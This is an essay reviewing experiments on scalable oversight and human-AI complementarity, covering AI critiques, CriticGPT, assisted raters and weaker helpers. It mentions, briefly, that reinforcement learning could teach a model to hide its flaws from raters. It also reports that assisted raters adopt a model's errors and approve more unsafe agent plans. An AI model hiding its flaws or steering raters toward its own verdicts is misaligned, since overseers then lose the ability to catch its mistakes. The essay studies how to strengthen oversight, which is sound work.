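In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five models of different capability to summarise what a text says about a given topic and to critique such summaries. Human labellers then looked for flaws in the summaries and rated the critiques.

Labellers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but less than 70% of the best models'. Even so, they rated larger models' critiques as more helpful, including when each model criticised its own summaries. So over this range of models, critiques improved faster than flaws became harder to find. The best model's critiques were still substantially less helpful than people's comments.

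Saunders and colleagues doubted that the trend would always hold, writing that they had "no strong reason to believe" it was fundamental. It was less clear on simpler tasks whose answers a program could check, such as adding six-digit numbers or alphabetizing words. All the models had learned by imitating examples, which people wrote for the summaries and programs generated for the simpler tasks. The researchers did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly and could teach it to hide its flaws better.

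They also compared how well models could detect a poor summary with how well they could explain what was wrong with it, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. A more capable model may therefore still recognise more bad answers than it can help a person recognise.

### What critiques add to a person's review

In a separate experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people find flaws. Labellers listed as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages of up to about 3,000 words. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

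Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose. In model-written summaries, labellers found at least one flaw 54% of the time without critiques and 78% of the time with them.

People might have accepted false critiques, so the researchers also used summaries whose writers had planted misleading flaws and recorded them. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The writers judged 71% of the flaws reported with critiques to be valid, against 73% of those reported without. Critiques therefore helped people find more real flaws without making their reports much less reliable, although people still missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

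The critiques might have helped the labellers less if they had read the whole passage closely. They were told to read only as much of it as they needed, and most of the critiques pointed out something the summary had left out.

This experiment used only the best of the five models, so it shows that one model's critiques helped labellers find more flaws than they would have found alone. The finding about larger models concerns how helpful people thought the critiques were, which could easily differ from how much the critiques helped. A larger model might write clearer critiques and get higher ratings for them, while mostly naming flaws that labellers would have found anyway.

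### Reviewing code with a critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared a person working alone, an AI critic working alone, and the two together. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to find errors in code. To create training examples, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs they had inserted.

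The human baseline came from contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted some of these comments and kept others unchanged, but less often added their own.

Contractors missed fewer serious problems when they used CriticGPT than when they worked alone. They did not find more problems than CriticGPT did by itself, but they reported fewer nonexistent bugs and made fewer trivial complaints. Contractors working alone made the fewest false or trivial reports.

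Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how much false alarms matter. The contractor added nothing for someone who only wants to catch as many bugs as possible, but the contractor's deletions were valuable to someone who has to investigate every reported bug. McAleese and colleagues could also make CriticGPT more cautious, so it made fewer false reports but missed more real bugs. None of the settings they tried matched the balance that contractors achieved with its help.

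Adding a contractor to CriticGPT made no clear difference to which reviews raters preferred overall. On code with bugs that a reviewer had already found, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those contractors wrote alone 62.8% of the time. For reviews contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help, the figure was 60.4%, and the margins of error overlap.

Larger critics missed fewer of the inserted bugs, but special training also mattered a great deal. The researchers roughly extrapolated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much training compute to match a version of CriticGPT at this task. A general benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model helps people judge answers. This comparison covers critics working alone, so it does not show whether larger critics helped contractors more.

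CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, and asked people to review the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because the people with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which may have been worse to begin with.

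The results were much weaker when the researchers measured whether people reached the right verdict. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly change their accuracy.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They had to generate many attempts to get a correct solution to such hard problems, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version. But people most need help when an answer took a great deal of computation to produce, because it may have flaws that neither they nor a quick critique can find.

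### Talking to a model that is often wrong

An earlier experiment gave much more hopeful results on whether people with a model can reach the right verdict. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer multiple-choice questions by talking to an unreliable chat model. Participants could question the model however they liked but could not search the web, and they had to decide which of its claims to believe.

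One set of questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, and the other from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the whole story.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
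| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat both baselines by about 10 points or more, even when the researchers used their best prompting method for the model alone. But the results come from only four people on each task. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring far higher without help (84% and 89%) than the others or the model. This made sense for an experiment about supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor, but it also removed the two people who probably had the least to gain from the model's help.

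Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor could not do. Their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points from the first half of the assisted questions to the second, which suggests that seeing the answers taught them little about when to trust the model.

### Knowing the answer or judging the model

Part of this success may have a less encouraging explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. The researchers re-analysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered wrongly (5.6). A second dataset from the same researchers showed the same pattern. If careful questioning had exposed the model's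 errors, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

The number of messages is weak evidence for this, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. But a rough calculation shows that the rule could account for the result. If participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, they must have known about 43% of the answers to score 57% alone. If they kept those answers and copied the model on the other 57% of the questions, where it was right 57% of the time, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 76%, which is close to the 75% they actually scored.

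The calculation assumes the model did just as well on the questions people could not answer. The result would be lower if the model tended to miss the same questions as people, and higher with better prompting. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, about 5 points below participants' actual accuracy. They may have made up the difference by checking the model's claims. Several asked it for quotations and then looked for them in the story. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of these conversations and accuracy.

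If people do follow this rule, a better model will help them more, but they will improve less on its answers. Suppose the model's accuracy on the exam questions rose from 57% to 95%. Under the same assumptions, participants would score about 97%, so uplift would grow from 18 points to 40, while their lead over the model alone would shrink from 18 points to 2. Even that small lead depends on people having knowledge that the model lacks, and future models will probably lack less of it.

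### Harder questions and no overall advantage

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered each question alone, discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Everyone got four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

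Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. But they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong but, judging by the totals, gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 it had got right.

Some of the corrections took skill. In 40 of the 72 cases, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer when asked. Catching contradictions and piecing answers together may work less well on future models, which could be wrong without contradicting themselves.

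Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong. However, their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' did.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have helped.

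Another ten people researched the same questions online without any AI, and they were also right 73% of the time. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and it was so small that the true uplift could have been several points in either direction. Still, the two studies suggest that uplift depends a lot on the human baseline. Talking to a model added 16 points to what people already knew, while reading a model's answer added about one point to what they could find online.

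The model's answer also seems to have made people's scores more alike. Scores varied widely among the ten people without it, and two of them outscored all 106 participants who had it. Participants with the answer mostly scored close to the 75% they would have got by copying it. After doing their own research, they were more confident in the model's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence also rose in a second wave of the study, which paid $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

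| | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-3.5, no web | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4's answer, then online research | 73% (ten people, web only) | 75% | 73–74% |

### Fewer of the model's errors caught

The study by Shi and colleagues, cited earlier, is the largest of these tests and the closest to the work of supervising AI. Its items include factual questions and judgements about whether a model is being deceptive. Raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

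Raters' overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. With help, raters did better where the model was right but corrected far fewer of its errors, and these larger changes nearly cancelled out.

| | Sonnet's help | Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items the model got right | 65% | 63% |
| Change in raters' accuracy on those items | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
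| Share of items the model got wrong | 35% | 37% |
| Change in raters' accuracy on those items | −16.1 points | −14.4 points |
| Change in accuracy overall | −0.8 points | +2.0 points |

The loss matters more than the overall change when a rater's job is to catch a model's mistakes. Raters who mostly repeat a model's verdicts add little to its training, even if they are more accurate on average. In one group of items, raters judged whether detailed plans for an AI agent were safe. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With help, they became better at recognising safe plans, so they seem to have become more willing to approve plans in general.

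The effect of help also varied between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. But on a set of factual questions, Sonnet's help lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistants could not search the web for these questions, and one that could might have done less harm.

Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. On the deception items where Sonnet's favoured answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time, although they could not see which one Sonnet favoured. Gemini's method was meant to draw on people's own judgement, but on one large set of questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the parts itself, leaving raters mostly to review its answers.

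These comparisons are observational. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the results cannot show whether the method or the model made the difference. A small data-handling error also accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on one set of questions. Until the researchers corrected it, the software discarded a quarter of the unassisted responses because of their formatting, but almost none of the responses given with Gemini's help.

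A change of one or two points in overall accuracy could easily come from differences between the groups of raters. The fall of 14 to 16 points in corrected errors is harder to explain that way, especially since it occurred with both kinds of help.

When people stopped correcting the model's errors, they lost a large part of what they could contribute. Picking the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unassisted raters had it would have given an accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried to approximate this choice with automatic rules that picked the person's or the model's answer based on how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of task, model and method, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points lower than the better of the two sources alone.

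Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without a verdict. In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people given evidence this way relied on the model more appropriately. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's. This may not be enough by itself, because participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies first answered alone and still moved towards the model's wrong answers.

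## How a less accurate helper can add anything

In most of these experiments on judging answers, the model was right at least as often as the people it helped. A less accurate model can help only if the person uses some of its answers and rejects others. For example, if a person is right 70% of the time and the model is right 60% of the time, copying every answer would lower the person's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and ignoring every answer would leave it unchanged.

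### The break-even condition

The formula for assisted accuracy, *T* = *a*·*q1* + (1 − *a*)·*q0*, has a counterpart for the person alone. Let *h1* be the person's unaided accuracy on the questions the model gets right, and *h0* their unaided accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. The human baseline is then *a*·*h1* + (1 − *a*)·*h0*. Subtracting this from *T* shows that the model helps if

a·(q1 − h1) > (1 − a)·(h0 − q0)

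The left side is what the person gains on questions the model gets right, and the right side is what they lose on questions it gets wrong. Suppose *a* is 60% and the person, working alone, is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question. With the model's help, they are right on 80% of the questions it gets right. Whether they gain overall depends on how many of its errors they adopt.

| Accuracy where the model is right (q1) | Accuracy where the model is wrong (q0) | Assisted performance | Uplift |
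|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 72.8% | +2.8 points |
| 80% | 55% | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 68% | −2 points |

The model is right 60% of the time, so for every 10 points the person gains on questions it gets right, they can lose up to 15 on questions it gets wrong without doing worse overall. The model does not need to be more accurate than the person to help.

But meeting the condition takes some skill. On questions with two options, if the person and the model err independently, the model is right and the person wrong 18% of the time, and the person is right and the model wrong 28% of the time. To break even, the person must be 1.56 times as likely to switch to the model's answer when it is right as when it is wrong. To reach 72.8% accuracy, they would have to accept a third of the model's good corrections but only about a ninth of its bad ones.

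Real people seem to do only slightly better than break-even. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When an AI system contradicted someone's first answer, people switched 34% of the time if the system was right and 20% if it was wrong. At those rates, the person in the example would score 70.5%, and a helper that was right less than 58% of the time would make them do worse than they would alone. The systems in the datasets were right 77% of the time, so the same rates produced a gain of about 4.5 points. People might be warier of a system they knew was less accurate.

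Campagner and colleagues prove a related result about a person who is more accurate than the model and never changes an answer that matches the model's. Such a person achieves complementarity exactly when their switches to the model's answer are right more often than wrong. In three of the medical datasets described at the start, the helper is slightly weaker than the person, and the counts for each show where the gains came from.

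| | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Endoscopy, colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| Model-alone baseline | 78% | 80% | 73% |
| Clinicians' accuracy where the model was right, without and with help | 79% → 89% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 95% |
| Clinicians' accuracy where the model was wrong, without and with help | 78% → 86% | 73% → 63% | 52% → 42% |
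| Effect on overall accuracy where the model was right | +7.6 points | +3.7 points | +6.2 points |
| Effect on overall accuracy where the model was wrong | +1.7 points | −2.1 points | −2.8 points |
| Uplift | +9.4 points | +1.6 points | +3.4 points |

In both endoscopy datasets, clinicians lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy on the cases the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy still rose because the model was right about three or four times as often as it was wrong. The X-ray result is stranger because clinicians also improved on the cases the model got wrong, but it is based on only 288 judgements.

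### When people know which answers are shaky

People can choose well between their own answer and the model's if they know which questions they tend to get wrong. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time gets 55% of the harder half of the questions right and 85% of the easier half, and can tell which half a question belongs to. If they follow an independent 60% accurate helper on the harder half and trust themselves on the easier half, they score 72.5%, because the helper is more accurate than they are on the harder half despite being less accurate overall.

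If a person is equally sure of all their answers, a bare answer from this helper never justifies changing one, because when the two disagree on a question with two options, the person is right 61% of the time.

The disagreement still helps the person choose which answers to check again, because their answer is right 78% of the time when the model agrees with it and 61% when it doesn't. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. By the researchers' formula, two people who are each right 70% of the time and a helper that is right 60% of the time would together reach 74% if their errors were independent. In the ten datasets, this procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate than showing people the system's advice, but it needed the second person in 22–49% of cases.

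These examples assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the person's. Suppose instead that the model is right on 50% of the questions the person finds hard and 70% of the rest. It is still right 60% of the time, but a person who follows it on the hard half now scores 67.5%, which is worse than working alone. If the model is instead right on 70% of the hard questions and 50% of the rest, the same strategy gives 77.5%. The same user could therefore score 10 points higher with one model than with another that has an identical benchmark score.

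### Error overlap

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured overlap in an experiment with distorted photographs. They asked 145 people to sort the pictures into 16 categories, such as bear or oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition systems did the same task. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the answers in pairs, so the participants never saw a machine's answer.

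Combining a person's answer with a machine's could raise accuracy more than combining it with a second person's, even when the machine was less accurate than either person. This was because the machine's judgements were more independent of the first person's. The correlation between a person's judgements and a machine's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

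Their formula shows how far this can go. Let *sH* and *sM* be the strength of the person's and the machine's signals, meaning how clearly the right category stands out from the noise for each of them, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the best combination is

√[(sH² + sM² − 2ρ·sH·sM) / (1 − ρ²)]

A weaker machine always adds something if ρ is zero. If ρ is positive, it adds nothing when its strength relative to the person's equals ρ, because the person's signal then already contains everything in the machine's. At the correlations Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions, a machine needs about 79% of a person's strength to be more useful than a second person. If its signal were unrelated to the person's, 48% would be enough. AlexNet, the weakest of the five systems, did not always meet this threshold.

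Using confidence also made the combined answers more accurate. On the most distorted pictures, a person and a machine together were right 67.4% of the time when the statistical model used neither one's confidence. Adding only the person's confidence raised this to 70.1%, adding only the machine's raised it to 73.8%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%.

These figures show what is possible more than what a user would achieve. The statistical model was fitted on pictures with known categories to estimate how reliable and how correlated the two were, whereas a person with an assistant has to guess. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models, but it also uses a formula to combine the two judgements.

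*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines when a person can safely use a model without knowing exactly how reliable it is. It considers numerical estimates, which can be too high or too low. If the person tends to guess too high when an informative model guesses too low, and vice versa, giving the model some weight is sure to help. If both tend to err in the same direction, the more closely their errors match, the more accurate the model and the less accurate the person must be to guarantee that the model helps.

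In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give a formula for a cut-off in the correlation between a person's errors and a model's. Above this cut-off, they argue, no way of combining answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. The result calls for caution because their formula and their explanation disagree. When both partners have the same accuracy *a*, the formula reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%. No correlation can exceed 1, so this would mean that two partners who are each right 80% of the time can always gain from working together. In their explanation, however, they put the cut-off for the same pair at 0.8 and add that nearly perfect partners can gain only if their errors are almost unrelated. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near chance, so it can't establish the cut-off for accurate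 people and models.

The data from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment do support the general point that overlap matters. Among 4,000 human-machine pairs, those that Guo and colleagues placed below the cut-off scored an average of 4.2 points more than the better partner alone. Pairs at or above the cut-off gained 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

### When the model's confidence is informative

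A person who is equally unsure of everything can still benefit if the model's confidence shows which of its answers are right. Li and Steyvers (2025) measure this in *Beyond Accuracy* with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the model's confidence is uninformative, and 1 means every right answer comes with higher confidence than every wrong one.

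Their formula shows how much the 60% accurate model can help the 70% accurate person. If the AUC is 0.5, the person should ignore the model and will stay at 70%. With an AUC of 0.76 they could reach 75%, with 0.89 about 79%, and with 0.99 about 86%. These figures assume an ideal user, who knows exactly how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

Li and Steyvers then tested 110 people on a simpler task. Participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated assistants and could change their own answer. After each of the 100 rounds, they learned which colour was correct.

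| Model alone | AUC of the model's confidence | Person alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The last assistant raised its users' accuracy by 21 points even though it was slightly less accurate than they were, while the first, which was more accurate, raised it by only 10. People could use the last assistant well by following it when it is confident and answering for themselves otherwise. This would give an accuracy of 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 81%, and its users came close to that.

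The experiment's conditions favoured the weaker assistant, because its confidence was almost perfectly informative and participants had 100 rounds of feedback in which to learn this. In practice, more accurate models also tend to have more informative confidence. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between the two across 102 variants of open language models on a reading comprehension benchmark. The correlation is imperfect, so a less accurate model can have more informative confidence, but the more accurate model will usually be better in both respects. Someone who could only guess without help should follow the most accurate model.

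### Saving effort

A weaker helper may also be worth having because it saves work. (A poor one can waste time too, as CodeLlama-7b may have done for programmers.) Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a user who either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and solves the problem alone. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem costs λ in effort. If the user is right with probability *h* when working alone, they should accept the model's answer whenever its confidence is at least

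h − λ / (1 + β)

For a user who never makes mistakes, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the threshold is 75%. Even this user should therefore accept some answers that might be wrong, because checking them all would take too much effort.

The most accurate model may not be the most helpful one. If the user will solve a problem anyway, the model's accuracy on it makes no difference. A model that is less accurate on those problems can therefore help more overall, if it is reliable enough on other problems that the user can stop checking its answers to them.

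Bansal and colleagues built an artificial dataset on which a less accurate model helped the user more. A simple model trained for accuracy was right 85.8% of the time and gave the user an average payoff of 0.593. A version trained to maximise that payoff was right only 69.3% of the time but raised the payoff to 0.654.

The real datasets offer much less support. On all four, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the actual payoff fell after this training with both kinds of model the researchers tried. On two, the payoff fell to 0.5, which is what a perfect user would earn by solving every problem alone. The retrained models apparently had so little confidence in their answers that the user would never accept them. The experiments also relied on assumptions about users and involved no real people. They show that the most accurate model is not always the best partner, but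 give little reason to think that this often matters.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues show that a weak model can harm users who treat it as an independent second opinion, if they already have more than half of the clues it uses. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and a model suggests the same disease because of the same test. If the doctor treats this as independent confirmation, they will be too confident. But if the model also used something on a scan that the doctor hadn't seen, the benefit of that new information may outweigh the harm from counting the blood test twice.

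Let λ be the share of the model's clues that the user already has. When λ is above one half, the model helps only if the precision of its evidence is greater than

(τ0 + τH)·(2λ − 1)

Here τ0 is the precision of the background knowledge available to everyone, and τH is the precision of the user's evidence. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means smaller errors. If τ0 equals τH and the user counts shared evidence twice, a model that shares 60% of its clues with the user helps only if its evidence is at least 0.4 times as precise as the user's. A model that shares 75% needs evidence at least as precise as the user's, and above 75% no weaker model can help.

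*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on decisions with two options, adds the possibility that people discount the model's evidence. If they give that evidence a fraction β of the weight an independent source would deserve, a weak model does harm only when λ is above 1 − β/2. The cut-off is again 0.5 if they give it full weight, and rises to 0.875 if they give it a quarter. Distrust therefore protects people from a weak model that mostly repeats what they know, but it also means they gain less from a good one.

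Kong and colleagues applied this model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Help raised accuracy by 21 points, even though people gave the assistants only about a quarter of the weight an ideal user would have. The researchers estimate that the ideal weight would have added another 2.6 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Llama.

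ChatBench provides little evidence on double counting, because the people and models had too few clues in common for the researchers to estimate reliably how well people allowed for the overlap. Economists have found that people double-count in experiments on forming beliefs, so the problem is plausible. But it is not yet clear how often a weak chatbot harms its users this way.

### What a bare answer leaves out

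These theories mostly treat help as just an answer and a level of confidence. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude conversations in which a person and a model reach an answer that neither had at first. A language model can also offer evidence, part of a solution or a question, any of which may help even if its final answer is wrong.

Evidence matters most when the user can check it. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time can verify any suggestion perfectly, for example by reading the clause of the tax code that the model cites. They accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, so *q1* is 100% and *q0* stays at 70%. With the 60% accurate helper, they would score 88%. Even a helper that was right only 20% of the time would raise their score to 76%, though they would have to check 100 suggestions to correct six mistakes. Such a helper's usefulness depends less on its accuracy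 than on how long each check takes.

A partial solution can make *q0* higher than *h0*, so the person gains even where the model is wrong. For example, a model might correctly apply an exemption that an accountant had forgotten, but then make an arithmetic mistake and get the wrong total. The accountant, now reminded of the exemption, can work out the right total. Some of Recchia and colleagues' participants similarly pieced together right answers from a model whose original answer was wrong.

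Reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the used-car experiment, people who saw the extra information had a higher *q1* but a lower *q0*. Whether extra detail helps depends on whether the user checks it or just accepts it.

Help may also work by making the user think again. A question such as "did you check the date?" supplies no answer, but it may lead the user to find their own mistake. Campagner and colleagues' data may show this effect. In the ulcerative colitis dataset, clinicians corrected 52 answers that both they and the model had got wrong, and changed only 15 that both had got right to wrong ones. These changes produced a net gain of 37 correct diagnoses, out of 70 gained overall, and none of them could have come from adopting the model's answer. In the X-ray dataset, clinicians corrected 10 of the 14 errors they shared with the model.

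However, every clinician in these studies looked at each case twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look and not from the model. Researchers could test this by asking a control group to answer each case twice without help.

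## Experiments in which a weaker or flawed helper raised performance

Researchers have found gains from three kinds of help beyond a bare answer: quoted evidence, conversation and a structured approach to a problem. These gains are less certain than the headline figures suggest. Quotations helped fact-checkers when the model was clearly less accurate than they were, but stopped helping once the fact-checkers had more practice. Conversation with a small model helped more, though on many of the questions the model may not have been weaker than the people using it. A forecasting assistant with deliberately bad instructions also seemed to help, but it probably made the typical forecast worse.

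### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already determined which ones were. The workers could research each sentence online, so the human baseline is a non-specialist with a search engine.

The assistant was a version of Gemini trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Over all 1,918 sentences it was more accurate than the workers, at 87.7% compared with 75.1%. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the agreement between runs. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, less often than people working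 alone.

The researchers then split a pool of workers into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output. Accuracy on the 280 sentences rose significantly (p = 0.023) only in the group that saw the search results and the chosen quotations without the reasoning or verdict.

The paper reports the accuracy of the group without help as 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because people alone scored 71.3% on the sentences the assistant judged correctly and 61.5% on the others, which gives a weighted average of 67.4%. The quotations therefore raised accuracy by about 6 points, not 4.

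| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Seeing the model's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the model was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. The gain raised overall accuracy by about 9 points and the loss lowered it by about 6.5, leaving an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

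People who saw only the quotations could use the assistant's material without its conclusion, much as the professionals in Merali's second trial improved weak drafts. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, so the assistant apparently helped by picking out the relevant passages. Accuracy was lowest, at 64.9%, when people saw two opposed arguments side by side, one for each verdict, though this was not significantly below the baseline. Every kind of help also made people slower.

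The benefit of quotations is not firmly established. Even if none of the nine selections had any real effect, the chance of at least one result this significant would be about one in five. Quotations were not significantly better than the full display. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, people scored 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The harm from wrong verdicts is much clearer, because it was highly significant both with and without the bonus.

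Later, workers from the same pool did the task again with more practice. Without help they scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, slightly more than less practised workers had scored with quotations. Quotations from the same assistant no longer made a significant difference, and its full display with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Practised workers had probably learned to find the same passages themselves, so the quotations added little, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Some of the improvement may also have come from less able workers dropping out.

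Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the work. They used the assistant's verdict where it was confident and the majority verdict of several people on the other 280 sentences. This method was right 89.3% of the time when people had no help and 91.3% when they had quotations, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. But the group with quotations took part later and included returning workers. When practised workers did both versions over the same period, accuracy was 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. Nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from dividing the work. That benefit may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% confidence threshold using the same sentences.

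### Conversation with a small model

Unlike a fixed quotation, a chatbot can answer questions about what it has just written. ChatBench, the dataset that Kong and colleagues used to study double counting, appears to contain a clear case of a weaker helper of this kind. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) created it by having online workers answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, randomly chosen to be either GPT-4o or the small Llama-3.1-8B. They earned ten cents for each right answer, and the researchers took steps to stop them using other tools.

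Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 of these people to 396 questions. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjustment for question difficulty and user ability, Llama's help raised accuracy by 16 points and GPT-4o's by 24. If people had just copied Llama's answers, they would have done about 16 points worse than alone.

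The better model, GPT-4o, probably did help more than Llama, but by much less than its lead when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that neither model had a clear advantage, and the intervals for the two gains overlap, but gains can differ even when their intervals overlap. Riedl and Weidmann also estimate the net improvement, which is the share of answers that changed from wrong to right with help minus the share that changed from right to wrong. It was 20% with GPT-4o (95% interval 17.4% to 23%) and 12.7% with Llama (9.8% to 15.5%), and these intervals do not overlap. In an earlier version of the analysis, they put the gains at 29 points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama and called the difference significant.

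People using GPT-4o scored higher than people using Llama, but by only a fifth to about a third of the gap between the models themselves. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when both could answer in their own words. People who went straight to the chatbot scored 9 points higher with GPT-4o than with Llama, and people who had to write down their own answer first scored 5 points higher.

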